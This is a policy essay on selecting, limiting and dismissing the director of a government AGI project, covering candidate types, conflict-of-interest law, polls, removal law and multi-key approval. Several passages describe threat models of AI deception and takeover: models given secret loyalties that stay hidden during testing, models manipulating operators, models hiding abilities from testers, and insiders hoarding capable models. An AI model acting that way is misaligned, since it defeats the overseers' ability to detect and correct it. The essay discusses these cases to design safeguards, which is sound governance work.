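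The panel should give more weight to a candidate's decisions than to their outcomes. English hospital chiefs did not repeat their results when they moved to another hospital, and a World Bank manager's successes were only a modest guide to the next project. A candidate's record can look excellent because they ignored a warning and nothing went wrong, while someone who stopped in time may have only a missed deadline to show for it. A panel could have learned a lot about Phillips's willingness to report bad news from his review of the Apollo contractor, whether or not the fire had happened.

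People behave differently in new situations, so the fact that a manager once delayed a software release doesn't show that they would defy a president during a race with China. Former subordinates can provide some of the missing evidence, especially those who once brought the candidate bad news. The panel should find some of them itself, because candidates tend to nominate people who admire them.

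### Who wants the job?

The post might attract people because of the power it offers. Suppose that one in ten qualified people badly wants power, and that those people are five times as likely as the rest to apply. They would then make up about 36% of applicants. These numbers are invented, but people who badly want power would be overrepresented whenever they were more likely to apply. Beliefs about risk could also skew the applicant pool, since people who think AGI will probably be disastrous may refuse to build it, leaving a panel to choose among optimists.

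Inviting people who have not applied would help with both problems. But a reluctant leader isn't necessarily modest. Groves didn't want his job, yet his power kept growing once he had it. Ambition isn't always a bad sign either, because a director with none might not fight for chips or stand up to the Pentagon.

The panel can at least ask what candidates did with the authority they already had. Training a successor, leaving a post on time or giving an outside body the power to overrule them would count in their favour. The panel would have reason to look more closely at a candidate who begins by negotiating exemptions from the ethics rules, as Slaoui did before joining Operation Warp Speed.

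### Scoring two candidates

Suppose a panel marks two candidates out of ten on three of the criteria. The marks are invented, and "delivery" means building and running the organisation.

| | Delivery | Technical judgement | Willingness to stop | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |

A wins on the average. If the panel requires at least 5 on every criterion, A is out and B gets the job.

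Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for many jobs, but A's strengths make the weakness worse, because someone who builds quickly and rarely stops will reach a dangerous model sooner. A modest disagreement about weights could also change the appointment, since B moves ahead once willingness to stop counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other criteria.

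Multiplying the marks is another option. A gets 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 and B gets 7 × 6 × 7 = 294, so B wins without a cut-off. A very low mark sharply reduces the product, but an outstanding candidate could still make up for it with high marks elsewhere. If A scored 10 for both delivery and technical judgement, A would beat B by 300 to 294.

Setting a minimum mark for each quality prevents a candidate's strengths from offsetting a serious weakness, but the marks are uncertain. If the minimum is 5 and the panel's errors have a standard deviation of two points, a candidate who deserves a 6 will fail about 31% of the time, and one who deserves a 3 will pass about 16% of the time. Having several assessors mark separately would reduce those errors. Each extra minimum also shrinks the field. If each one ruled out a fifth of candidates independently, three would leave about half of them and six about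 a quarter.

The panel should therefore set high minimums only where a failure could be irreversible and a colleague could not make up for it. Delivery doesn't need a high minimum, since a strong deputy can run construction and a late project can recover. Technical judgement needs a lower minimum. A director can rely on a chief scientist, as Groves relied on Oppenheimer, but has to understand a warning well enough to act on it. Security vetting is already a minimum, since someone who fails it can't take the job.

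A director should have to meet a high minimum standard of candour. The board and the president can correct many of a director's mistakes if they hear about them, but not if the director hides the evidence. The minimum standard for willingness to halt work should also be high. Others could order a halt, but the director may be the only person with both the authority and the knowledge to act in time.

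Appetite for power is the hardest quality to assess. A director who wanted to misuse the project could do more damage than one who was merely slow or mistaken, so there is a strong argument for requiring a minimum score. But the panel would be guessing at most candidates' scores, and a skilled manipulator might get the highest. The panel should reject anyone with a clear history of abusing authority, and assume that some of the people who pass would still abuse it if they could act alone.

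## Should the director be a scientist, a general, a company chief or a politician?

Hardly anyone would score well on all six criteria, so a government will have to make up for some weakness in whichever director it chooses. An AI scientist may never have run anything large, and a general may not understand the models. The head of a frontier lab probably owns part of it. A politician may know little about either AI or construction. The scientist has the best claim to the job, as long as somebody else runs construction, because a director can delegate that more safely than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

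### An AI scientist

A director who has trained models and studied how they fail can ask the team presenting a safety case which tests they left out, whether the model could have recognised the tests they ran as tests, and what result would have changed their minds. A director without that background can ask the same questions but has to take the answers on trust. Researchers may also be more willing to bring a half-formed worry to someone who will understand it.

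Being good at research doesn't make someone good at running a large organisation, as Schwitters showed at the Super Collider and Markram at the Human Brain Project. Oppenheimer, the usual counterexample, ran only a laboratory, while Groves dealt with the factories, the money and the Army. A scientist in charge of an AGI project would need a deputy with spending authority similar to Groves's.

The scientist's background also matters. Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so a university professor may not know how the newest models work. A lab scientist will know, but may own shares in the lab and favor its methods. Either may have spent years arguing in public that alignment is easy or that it is hopeless. A panel could check whether a candidate has already made up their mind by asking which experimental results would lead them to stop the project and which would lead them to continue.

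### A general or an engineering organiser

Most of the director's daily work would be familiar to a senior officer from the Army's engineering or supply branches, who knows how to manage contractors, get priority for scarce materials and enforce secrecy rules. An officer also lives on a public salary and probably has no stake in any lab. And a president could expect a general to obey an order to halt a training run.

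But a general would probably also obey an order to keep going, as Groves did once Germany was no longer a rival. An officer with a deadline for AGI might come to see the safety team as a source of delay. Military command would also make the project look like a weapons programme, which could alarm China and put off researchers who have well-paid jobs elsewhere.

Defenders of appointing a general can point to Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who wrote the harshest warning anyone gave about the Apollo contractor. They can also argue that an officer follows orders as given, so the president could write the conditions for stopping into them. That is a good argument, but a general would need a scientist to decide what those conditions are and whether the model has met them.

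A civilian who has built power stations or chip factories would bring most of the skills a general would, without the military associations. Either would make an excellent deputy in charge of construction and security.

### The head of a frontier lab

Lab chiefs already do the job most like the director's. They decide when to train a model, they have had to pause work after incidents, and they know which of their researchers tend to be right. An outsider would need months to learn this, and a great deal could go wrong in that time if AI systems were speeding up the research.

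Company chiefs also have the loyalty of their staff, which the government cannot simply transfer to someone else. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees helped bring him back. A government that took over a lab and put a stranger in charge might lose much of the staff to a competitor.

Money may explain some of that loyalty. According to an account excerpted by Slashdot, some employees feared losing a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. A state laboratory would have no shares to offer, so a chief who moved there might bring fewer people than expected. Strong personal loyalty also has a disadvantage, because staff who can force a board to reinstate its chief executive might also try to stop a president from removing a director.

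Rivalry between the labs is harder to get around. The project would need researchers from several labs, but only one of their chiefs could run it, and that person would decide whose methods to use and whose to drop. The chiefs also disagree about policy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman thinks the benefits of AI justify some harm and sees a remaining gap between OpenAI and Anthropic over regulation. Anthropic's staff might not enjoy working for Altman, nor OpenAI's staff for Amodei.

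Altman has tried to sound less competitive. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or "suck up all value". In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety must determine how fast OpenAI moves, whatever the business pressure. Such statements are easy for a chief executive to make. An executive who left a lab a few years ago might be more acceptable to everyone than a serving one, but would know less about current models with every month away.

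#### What the conflict-of-interest law requires

A lab chief who became a US official would come under section 208 of the federal criminal code. An official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, explains that it prohibits an executive branch employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own financial interests. The financial interests of these people and bodies count as the employee's own:

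- a spouse or minor child
- a general partner
- an organisation in which the employee is an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee
- anyone with whom the employee is negotiating about a future job, or has already agreed one

The law applies only when a matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). Giving a contract to a lab would clearly have such an effect on someone who owned shares in it. A part-time appointee would still be covered, because the statute, in the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), also names "special" government employees, a category for temporary staff. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a lab chief who joined the government only as an adviser would face the same restriction. A deliberate breach can bring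 up to five years in prison. Slaoui avoided the usual rules at Operation Warp Speed by working as a contractor.

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* sorts the rules into disqualification, disclosure and divestiture. Disqualification, also called recusal, means staying out of matters that affect one's own financial interests. That is easy for an official who owns a few shares in a company the department rarely deals with. But a director who owned part of a frontier lab would have to stay out of choosing contractors, merging the labs and probably deciding which models to sell, so somebody else would in effect be running the project.

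The official responsible for an appointment can instead grant a waiver. The employee must disclose the interest fully, and the official must decide in writing and in advance that it is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. If a company chief owned 1% of a lab worth $500 billion, a government contract that raised the lab's value by 2% would make the chief $100 million richer, which no honest official could call insubstantial. But the official who grants the waiver may be the one who most wants to hire the candidate, and section 208 does not apply to the president.

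That leaves selling the shares. The government can issue a certificate that lets the seller defer capital gains tax if the proceeds go into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. But selling shares doesn't end every tie to a company. A chief who took leave from a lab and had agreed to return would still have a disqualifying interest in it.

Divestment matters more under the funding scheme that Harris and Harris suggest. They doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, so they would let private investors share the profits from any model that the project could sell securely. If the labs merged, the project might divide those profits according to what each lab was worth at the time. A director who still owned shares in one lab would then profit from a generous valuation of that lab and from every decision that a model was safe to sell. Harris and Harris warn that the scheme could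 let companies capture the people meant to control them.

With a strict rule, the government might lose its preferred candidate, as it might have lost Slaoui, but it's better to learn before the appointment that someone won't give up their shares.

#### Doubts about candour

Harris and Harris also report doubts about the character of one lab chief, whom they do not name. A frontier AI researcher accused the chief of habitual lying and a hunger for power, and said the chief would probably be among the worst people to run a government AI project. This surprised Harris and Harris enough that they interviewed several others who had dealt with the chief professionally. The interviewees' views varied, but most broadly agreed with the researcher.

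These are opinions from anonymous people, who may have had grievances or worked for a competitor. Harris and Harris do not say how they chose the interviewees. The interviews are a good reason to speak to former colleagues before appointing any lab chief, but they don't show that a particular chief is unfit.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about Sam Altman, the chief of OpenAI. The reporters discuss it in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), and *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the part about China. According to the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When they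 asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things." The article says he made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that never came. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later called the claim a sales pitch.

Kanchwala's summary includes no reply from Altman on this point. Altman may have believed a rumour, and the officials' failure to find a project doesn't show that he made it up. But if the account is accurate, he asked for public money based on a claim he could not support. This matters for the job because a director would regularly tell the president how close China was, and the president could decide whether to pause based on the answer.

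PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* describes an alleged scheme to make world powers, including China and Russia, compete to fund OpenAI. The New Yorker, citing documents and former employees, reports that executives dropped the plan after staff talked about resigning. OpenAI calls that description of the plan ridiculous and says people only discussed general ideas for encouraging countries to cooperate.

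The AI critic Gary Marcus wants outsiders to review Sam Altman's decisions. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (Marcus, 2026), he asks readers if they would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a bioweapon. The question applies equally to a general or a professor.

### A senior official or politician

*Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) argues that democratic governments should build AGI themselves instead of just regulating the companies that build it, because pressure from shareholders and ambitious executives will lead companies to neglect the public interest. It proposes a national AGI agency, perhaps funded partly by a special tax on technology companies. A senior official could bring such an agency support in Congress and enough standing to settle disputes between departments, as Webb did for NASA. Voters could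 also hold the president responsible for the official's results, which they can't do with a company's chief executive.

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project. They concluded that if a single department oversaw it, that would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked did not think the government would run the project well from day to day. These specialists thought that frontier AI changes too fast and that the government isn't equipped to commit people and money as quickly as the work requires.

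Harris and Harris give no numbers, and their interviewees were not a random sample. But some of the sceptics worked for the government, which makes the finding more persuasive, because people rarely understate their employer's abilities to strangers. Some of the problem may be fixable, since Congress could exempt the project from ordinary hiring and purchasing rules. Warp Speed showed that a federal programme can commit billions of dollars quickly when its leaders have permission.

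If the specialists are right, the public official's job is to supervise the director. Harris and Harris would have the government set the general course and closely monitor security, control of the AI, and whether the chain of command is working as intended. The project would be a partnership with the labs. The government would pay for the safety and oversight work, because investors have little reason to.

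A supervisor like this needs independent information more than technical brilliance. Dozens of people in the labs and the government told Harris and Harris that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. The supervising official should therefore have the right to question any researcher without the director in the room, which would have helped Webb before the Apollo fire.

Putting a politician directly in command would raise two further problems. Harris and Harris point out that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody had chosen them with that in mind. The project could also become one party's project and lose its director or budget at the next election. Neither party could count on public confidence to protect the project. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles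 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

### A scientist and an organiser together

Two people sharing the job, as Moncef Slaoui and Gustave Perna did at Operation Warp Speed, would meet more of the criteria than any one person could. One, a scientist, would judge the models, and the other, an organiser, would get the chips, electricity and buildings.

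With two leaders, though, staff who are refused by one can ask the other, and each leader can blame the other when something goes wrong. The engineers and physicists at the Super Collider spent two years fighting over control. A written division of authority would prevent some of this. For example, either leader could stop work on a model, but both would have to agree to resume it.

Even then, the scientist and the organiser would have to make some decisions together. A scientist who wants more monitoring, for example, also needs more chips from the organiser. They should agree on monitoring's share of the chips before training starts, when neither is under pressure to finish.

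The scientist and the organiser don't need to be equals. Groves outranked Oppenheimer, which made sense when the hardest part was producing the material for a bomb. In an AGI project the organiser should report to the scientist, because the most dangerous mistake would be to continue with an unsafe model. An organiser in charge who cared mainly about the schedule could overrule the scientist who had noticed the danger.

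### Would a committee be better?

A committee would leave no single person in control of the technology. A foreign government would have to bribe or threaten several people instead of one, and an AI model that had learned to manipulate its operators would have to manipulate several too. Harris and Harris take the risk of manipulation seriously enough to suggest that nobody should be alone with a highly persuasive model.

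Committees can also judge better than individuals. Suppose that each person would spot a serious flaw in a model 70% of the time and would wrongly reject a harmless model 10% of the time. The numbers are invented. If the members judge independently, the results depend on how many have to approve:

| Who must approve the model | Chance of stopping a flawed model | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
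| --- | --- | --- |
| One director | 70% | 10% |
| Both members of a pair | 91% | 19% |
| At least three of a committee of five | 84% | 1% |
| At least four of a committee of five | 97% | 8% |

The pair catches more flaws than a lone director but also causes nearly twice as many needless delays. A committee of five that needs four votes does better than the lone director on both counts, which supports the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for her oversight board. The advantage shrinks if the members aren't independent, and it would disappear if they always agreed. Five people who read the same safety case and once worked at the same lab will tend to miss the same flaw.

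Critics say a committee would be too slow to make decisions at the pace Aschenbrenner and Bostrom expect. Harris and Harris agree that checks and balances slow a project down, and add that secrecy limits how many people can know enough to take part in a decision. Committees can also stop making decisions, as Groves's had by 1945. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's board only pretended to oversee it, though some current employees disagreed.

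Specialists told Harris and Harris that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, under additional checks, because there might be no time to ask the president. This is a partial precedent for an AGI project, which could list the urgent decisions that one person may make alone.

The list could be short, because most of the urgent decisions are about stopping. A director who halts a run at night can explain it to a committee in the morning, and if the committee disagrees, the project has lost a few hours. Approving a more dangerous step can usually wait for a meeting. A cyberattack on the project might be an exception, since staff may need to use a new model quickly to defend against it. A committee is therefore well suited to approving models, but the project would still need a director for everything else.

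### Whom does the public trust?

Pollsters have recently asked Americans about institutions rather than what kind of person should be in charge. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) came closer when it asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to build AI. University researchers got 50% and the US military 49%, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). The scientist and the general effectively tied, but the survey predates ChatGPT by almost four years.

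Among the newer polls, a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025 has the question closest to who should run a project. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked of increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half wanted a public-private or multinational partnership. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

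Three other polls asked who should make the decisions. One is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The others are Anthropic's first Public Record survey (2026) and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
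| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September and October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI | International scientific organisations and national regulators near the top, technology companies fourth |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, November and December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
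| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when there is a dispute over AI safety | US government 49%, AI companies 15% |

The companies do badly in all three, including the one an AI company paid for, so a lab chief would start at a disadvantage. Independent experts do well when they are an option. Fathom's *AI Governance* also found that people trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure guardrails on AI more than they trusted technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials. That helps the scientist's case a little, although trusting experts to set limits is different from wanting one to run a huge organisation.

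Poll answers depend heavily on the options offered, and also on the wording. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, without listing independent experts as an option, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. Multinational partnerships were popular in RAND's survey, but Fathom found that support for international coordination on AGI fell sharply when the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

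Many people apparently want companies and the government to share the work, which was the most common view in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults. That view fits a partnership in which the labs supply the researchers and a public official supervises the director. But the official would need some independence from the White House to benefit from that support, since only 11% of voters in the Fox News poll wanted the president to oversee AI.

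## How should the director be appointed, limited and removed?

In the United States, the president would probably choose the director of a state AGI project. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president could probably dismiss the director at any time and for any reason. That power would help if the director turned out badly, but a president who wanted to misuse the project could use it to remove a good director. Congress can now do little to limit this power, but it can still decide whose approval the project needs before acting.

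### Why good character is not enough

Anyone who tries to seize a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could do these people's work, so their refusal would no longer matter. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty that would stay hidden during testing and matter only once the army and the ministries depended on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade until nobody could stop them.

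Replacing an army would take machines in the field as well as software, so that danger is probably the most distant. Insiders who kept the best models to themselves could do harm much sooner. A single national project would make this easier, because no other organisation would have a comparable model to help it notice or resist them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to check them for hidden loyalties. Refusals would restrain people who only use the models, but anyone who can retrain a model can train it to stop refusing. The director should therefore not be able to order retraining on their own.

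Harris and Harris warn that a four-year political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They also think that choosing the right people will not be enough, because power may corrupt them and the models may learn to persuade or compel their operators. Secrecy would already keep the group in charge small, and AI agents could shrink it further by doing the researchers' work. One frontier researcher told them that at OpenAI the group might eventually be just Greg Brockman, the company's president.

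### The director or the president?

A director could abuse the project by hiding a model's abilities from the president or lending the model to political friends. The best protection against this is a superior who can dismiss the director quickly. But the president could also abuse the project, for example by ordering the director to use a model against opponents or to skip a safety test before an election. In that case, the country needs a director who can refuse without being dismissed.

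Making the director harder to dismiss tends to make it harder to stop one who goes wrong, and impossible if nobody has the power to dismiss. But if the president can dismiss the director at will, one who refuses an order may be removed the same day. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order that night. The public was outraged, and Nixon left office ten months later, but if a project is secret, the public might never learn of such an order.

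### Routes into the job

The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who must be confirmed by the Senate, from inferior officers, who work under another official's supervision. Congress can let the president, a department head or a court appoint inferior officers without a Senate vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

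| Route | Senate vote | Who can dismiss the director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president appoints a principal officer | Yes | The president |
| A department head appoints an inferior officer | Only if Congress requires it | The department head, and perhaps the president directly |
| A contractor appoints its own manager | No | The contractor, under pressure from the government |

Senate confirmation would give the public its best look at a candidate. Senators could ask under oath about shares in the labs, past safety decisions and what the candidate would do if the president ordered a dangerous test. But confirmation is slow, and an impatient president might prefer to run the project through a White House adviser, who needs no Senate vote. After confirmation, Congress can remove the director only by impeachment, which takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

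Having a contractor choose the director would put the choice one step further from the president, as at the Super Collider. If the government did this for AGI, it should reserve the right in the contract to reject the contractor's choice.

### What did *Trump v. Slaughter* change?

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed him to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He cited none of these grounds and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

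On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overturning a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. Voters know whom to blame when the president has that power. The argument has some force for AGI, since a director whom no elected person could remove would be alarming.

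A fixed term gives the director little protection from dismissal after this ruling. The Supreme Court accepts that Congress may limit how long an officer serves, but the president can still dismiss the officer earlier. A five-year term would therefore be a maximum. The president would need the Senate's approval to reappoint the director, and an early dismissal would be more conspicuous.

On the same day, the Court voted 5–4, according to Ballotpedia, to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in her post while she contests her dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An AGI project has no such history. But the dissenting justices asked why central banking alone should get an exception, and later cases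 may test the limits of that exception.

The Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers from removal. Earlier rulings allowed this for some who had limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who spent billions of dollars and decided what to train would hardly fit that description. The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term that only two cabinet secretaries acting together can cut short, but even that director may now be easier to remove than the statute provides.

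Congress probably has more freedom to protect overseers from dismissal if they only investigate. The Supreme Court noted that an office with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply be helping Congress to legislate. GAO, Congress's audit office, already does this kind of work, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. So Congress could protect the members of a body that inspects the project and reports to it, but probably not the members of a board that can forbid a training run.

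### Can Congress restrain a president who can dismiss anyone?

Congress still writes the procedures agencies must follow. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general rules, and suggests two that would suit a board: a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority for important votes. Congress could combine them in a law that requires the board's written approval before any model passes a checkpoint. The president could dismiss members who voted no, but the Senate would have to confirm their replacements.

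The drafting would matter a great deal. Suppose a board has five seats, approval takes two-thirds of the members in office, and the president dismisses two opponents. Two of the remaining three can then approve anything. If approval instead takes four votes, however many seats are empty, the three remaining members can't approve anything. Congress would also have to stop the president from filling the empty seats with acting members.

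Under this design, any fight over the board leads to a halt. That is safer for a dangerous model, but it gives the president a motive to ignore the board or move the work to another agency. The president might also argue in court that the rule interferes with command of the armed forces. Nobody has tested such a law since *Slaughter*, and the Congressional Research Service warns that procedures like these may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

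Congress could also take back powers it has delegated. But as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion, the president would probably veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress would do better to write the limits into the law that creates the project, when the president still wants its votes.

### The oversight board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts on her oversight board, and an act of Congress to make its decisions binding. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors. The board would need a supermajority for more important decisions, but a simple majority could settle those that are easy to reverse, such as a new testing method.

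Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people.

That board's loss of its quorum is a warning. Its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum, according to the board's inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025). Another member's term ended in October, which left Patricia Lee as both acting chair and the only member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). Members could once stay on until a successor arrived, but Congress largely ended this in a 2020 defence law (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*,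 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice.

So a president can disable a safety board by leaving its seats empty, which attracts less attention than dismissing its members. The weapons sites kept operating while the board shrank because the Energy Department never needed the board's permission. If an AGI project needed its board's permission to operate, empty seats would force it to stop, giving the president a reason to keep them filled.

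Choosing the experts would be harder than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who had were more worried. She would choose people who understand these risks, from government testing bodies and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. That makes sense, but a president who expected such people to refuse too often could fill the board with eminent researchers who had never studied the problem. That board would also meet a legal requirement for "AI experts", so the law should name the knowledge that members need, including how a model can deceive its testers.

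Members might also become too friendly with the project, because they would visit the same sites as its managers and perhaps hope for jobs there. Banning them from working for the project or its contractors for some years after they leave would help. Staggered terms would also help, because no president could then replace everyone at once by waiting for their terms to end. Neither measure will help if the director controls what members hear.

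### How will the overseers find out?

Harris and Harris want overseers to talk to researchers "directly and constantly" instead of relying on what managers pass on, and would add a duty to report problems. A former researcher told them labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. In a state project, such conversations should be a normal part of the job, so nobody attracts suspicion by having one.

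An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an ordinary inspector general's office, which can demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers, would lack the technical knowledge to do this. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. The auditors would also try to break the project's safety methods, to see whether a fix had removed a model's bad behaviour or only hidden it. But inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, so some of the auditors should work for Congress.

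Staff need a way to disagree that leads to a decision. In some agencies, a dissent channel only passes the complaint on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the dispute to three reviewers, ideally experts from outside the complainant's chain of command, and the complainant can appeal their decision. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this version, and would let a surrogate argue the case so that the complainant could stay anonymous, because people have sometimes suffered retaliation even in agencies that forbid it. In a compartmentalised project, however, a surrogate would not always protect the complainant's anonymity, because only six people might know about the experiment in question.

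The law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But a researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may not be able to show a specific danger until it is too late. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover some false alarms too, but the project can investigate a concern only if someone raises it.

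All these arrangements give more people access to secret information. If the project had 300 core researchers, a dozen overseers would increase the number of insiders by only 4%. That figure slightly understates the added security risk, because each researcher may know one part of the work, while a board member would know most of it. The overseers should go through the same vetting as the researchers, and they rarely need access to the model weights.

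### When a dismissal doesn't work

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, as it did on 17 November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. The only reason it gave was that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

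The board could not make his dismissal last, whether or not he deserved it. The staff had another place to work, the directors had not given them a persuasive reason to stay, and the company was worth little without its staff.

A government would be in a stronger position, since it would own the weights and the computers, and employees could not lawfully take their secret work to a competitor. But they could still resign together in the middle of a race with China. Before dismissing the director, whoever has that power should therefore have a deputy ready whom the staff respect, and evidence that at least the cleared employees can see.

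A director who relied on AI agents for most of the research would need less support from the staff to hold on to power, and could keep using them after being dismissed if the passwords still worked. Dismissal should therefore end the director's access to the models immediately. A separate official should control that access and be able to suspend it for a few days while the board or the president looks into an accusation.

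### Borrowing from nuclear command

Advocates of joint control often have in mind safeguards like the requirement that two officers act together to launch an American land-based missile. This requirement restrains the people who carry out the order, but not the president who gives it. Military advisers must pass on and implement the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Neither they nor Congress need to agree, according to an earlier version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. An AGI project that copied this system faithfully would be well protected against a rogue director but would have no safeguard if the president went rogue.

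Harris and Harris start from nuclear command and list questions designers would still have to settle, including which decisions need several independent sign-offs and how to spot a keyholder who is under duress. They also note that a missile crew has very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI model can ask it for almost anything. A code can confirm who is giving an instruction, but not whether the instruction is acceptable. The project would have to require joint approval for whole categories of action, such as removing a model's safeguards or using it without keeping a record, and have people check the records for requests that slipped through.

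#### How many keys?

Suppose that each of five keyholders would approve a particular abuse with probability 0.2. If one of them decides alone, the chance that it goes ahead is 20%. If at least three have to approve, and they judge independently, it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keyholders approve. The table adds other rules and uses a 90% chance that each keyholder would approve a legitimate request. All the probabilities are invented.

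| Who has to approve | Abuse goes ahead | Legitimate request goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One keyholder | 20% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Giving five people access is much worse than giving it to one if each can act alone. Requiring all five to agree almost rules out abuse, but it also blocks four in ten legitimate requests. Requiring three or four of the five to agree looks like a reasonable compromise. It also removes much of the worry about delay, because the project can go ahead while one of them is ill or unreachable.

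The calculation fails if one person appoints all five. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the president picks five people who will approve anything, and an 80% chance that the president picks five who will refuse the abuse. Each keyholder still has a 20% chance of approving, but they now always agree, so the abuse goes ahead 20% of the time, as it would with a single key.

Dismissal at will makes this worse, because a president could keep replacing keyholders who refused. On average, the president would find three willing ones after trying 15 people, even without choosing them for loyalty. Senate confirmation would slow this down and make it public. Congress could also have a court appoint some of the keyholders, if they count as inferior officers, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the president could then dismiss them.

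### Giving other countries a key

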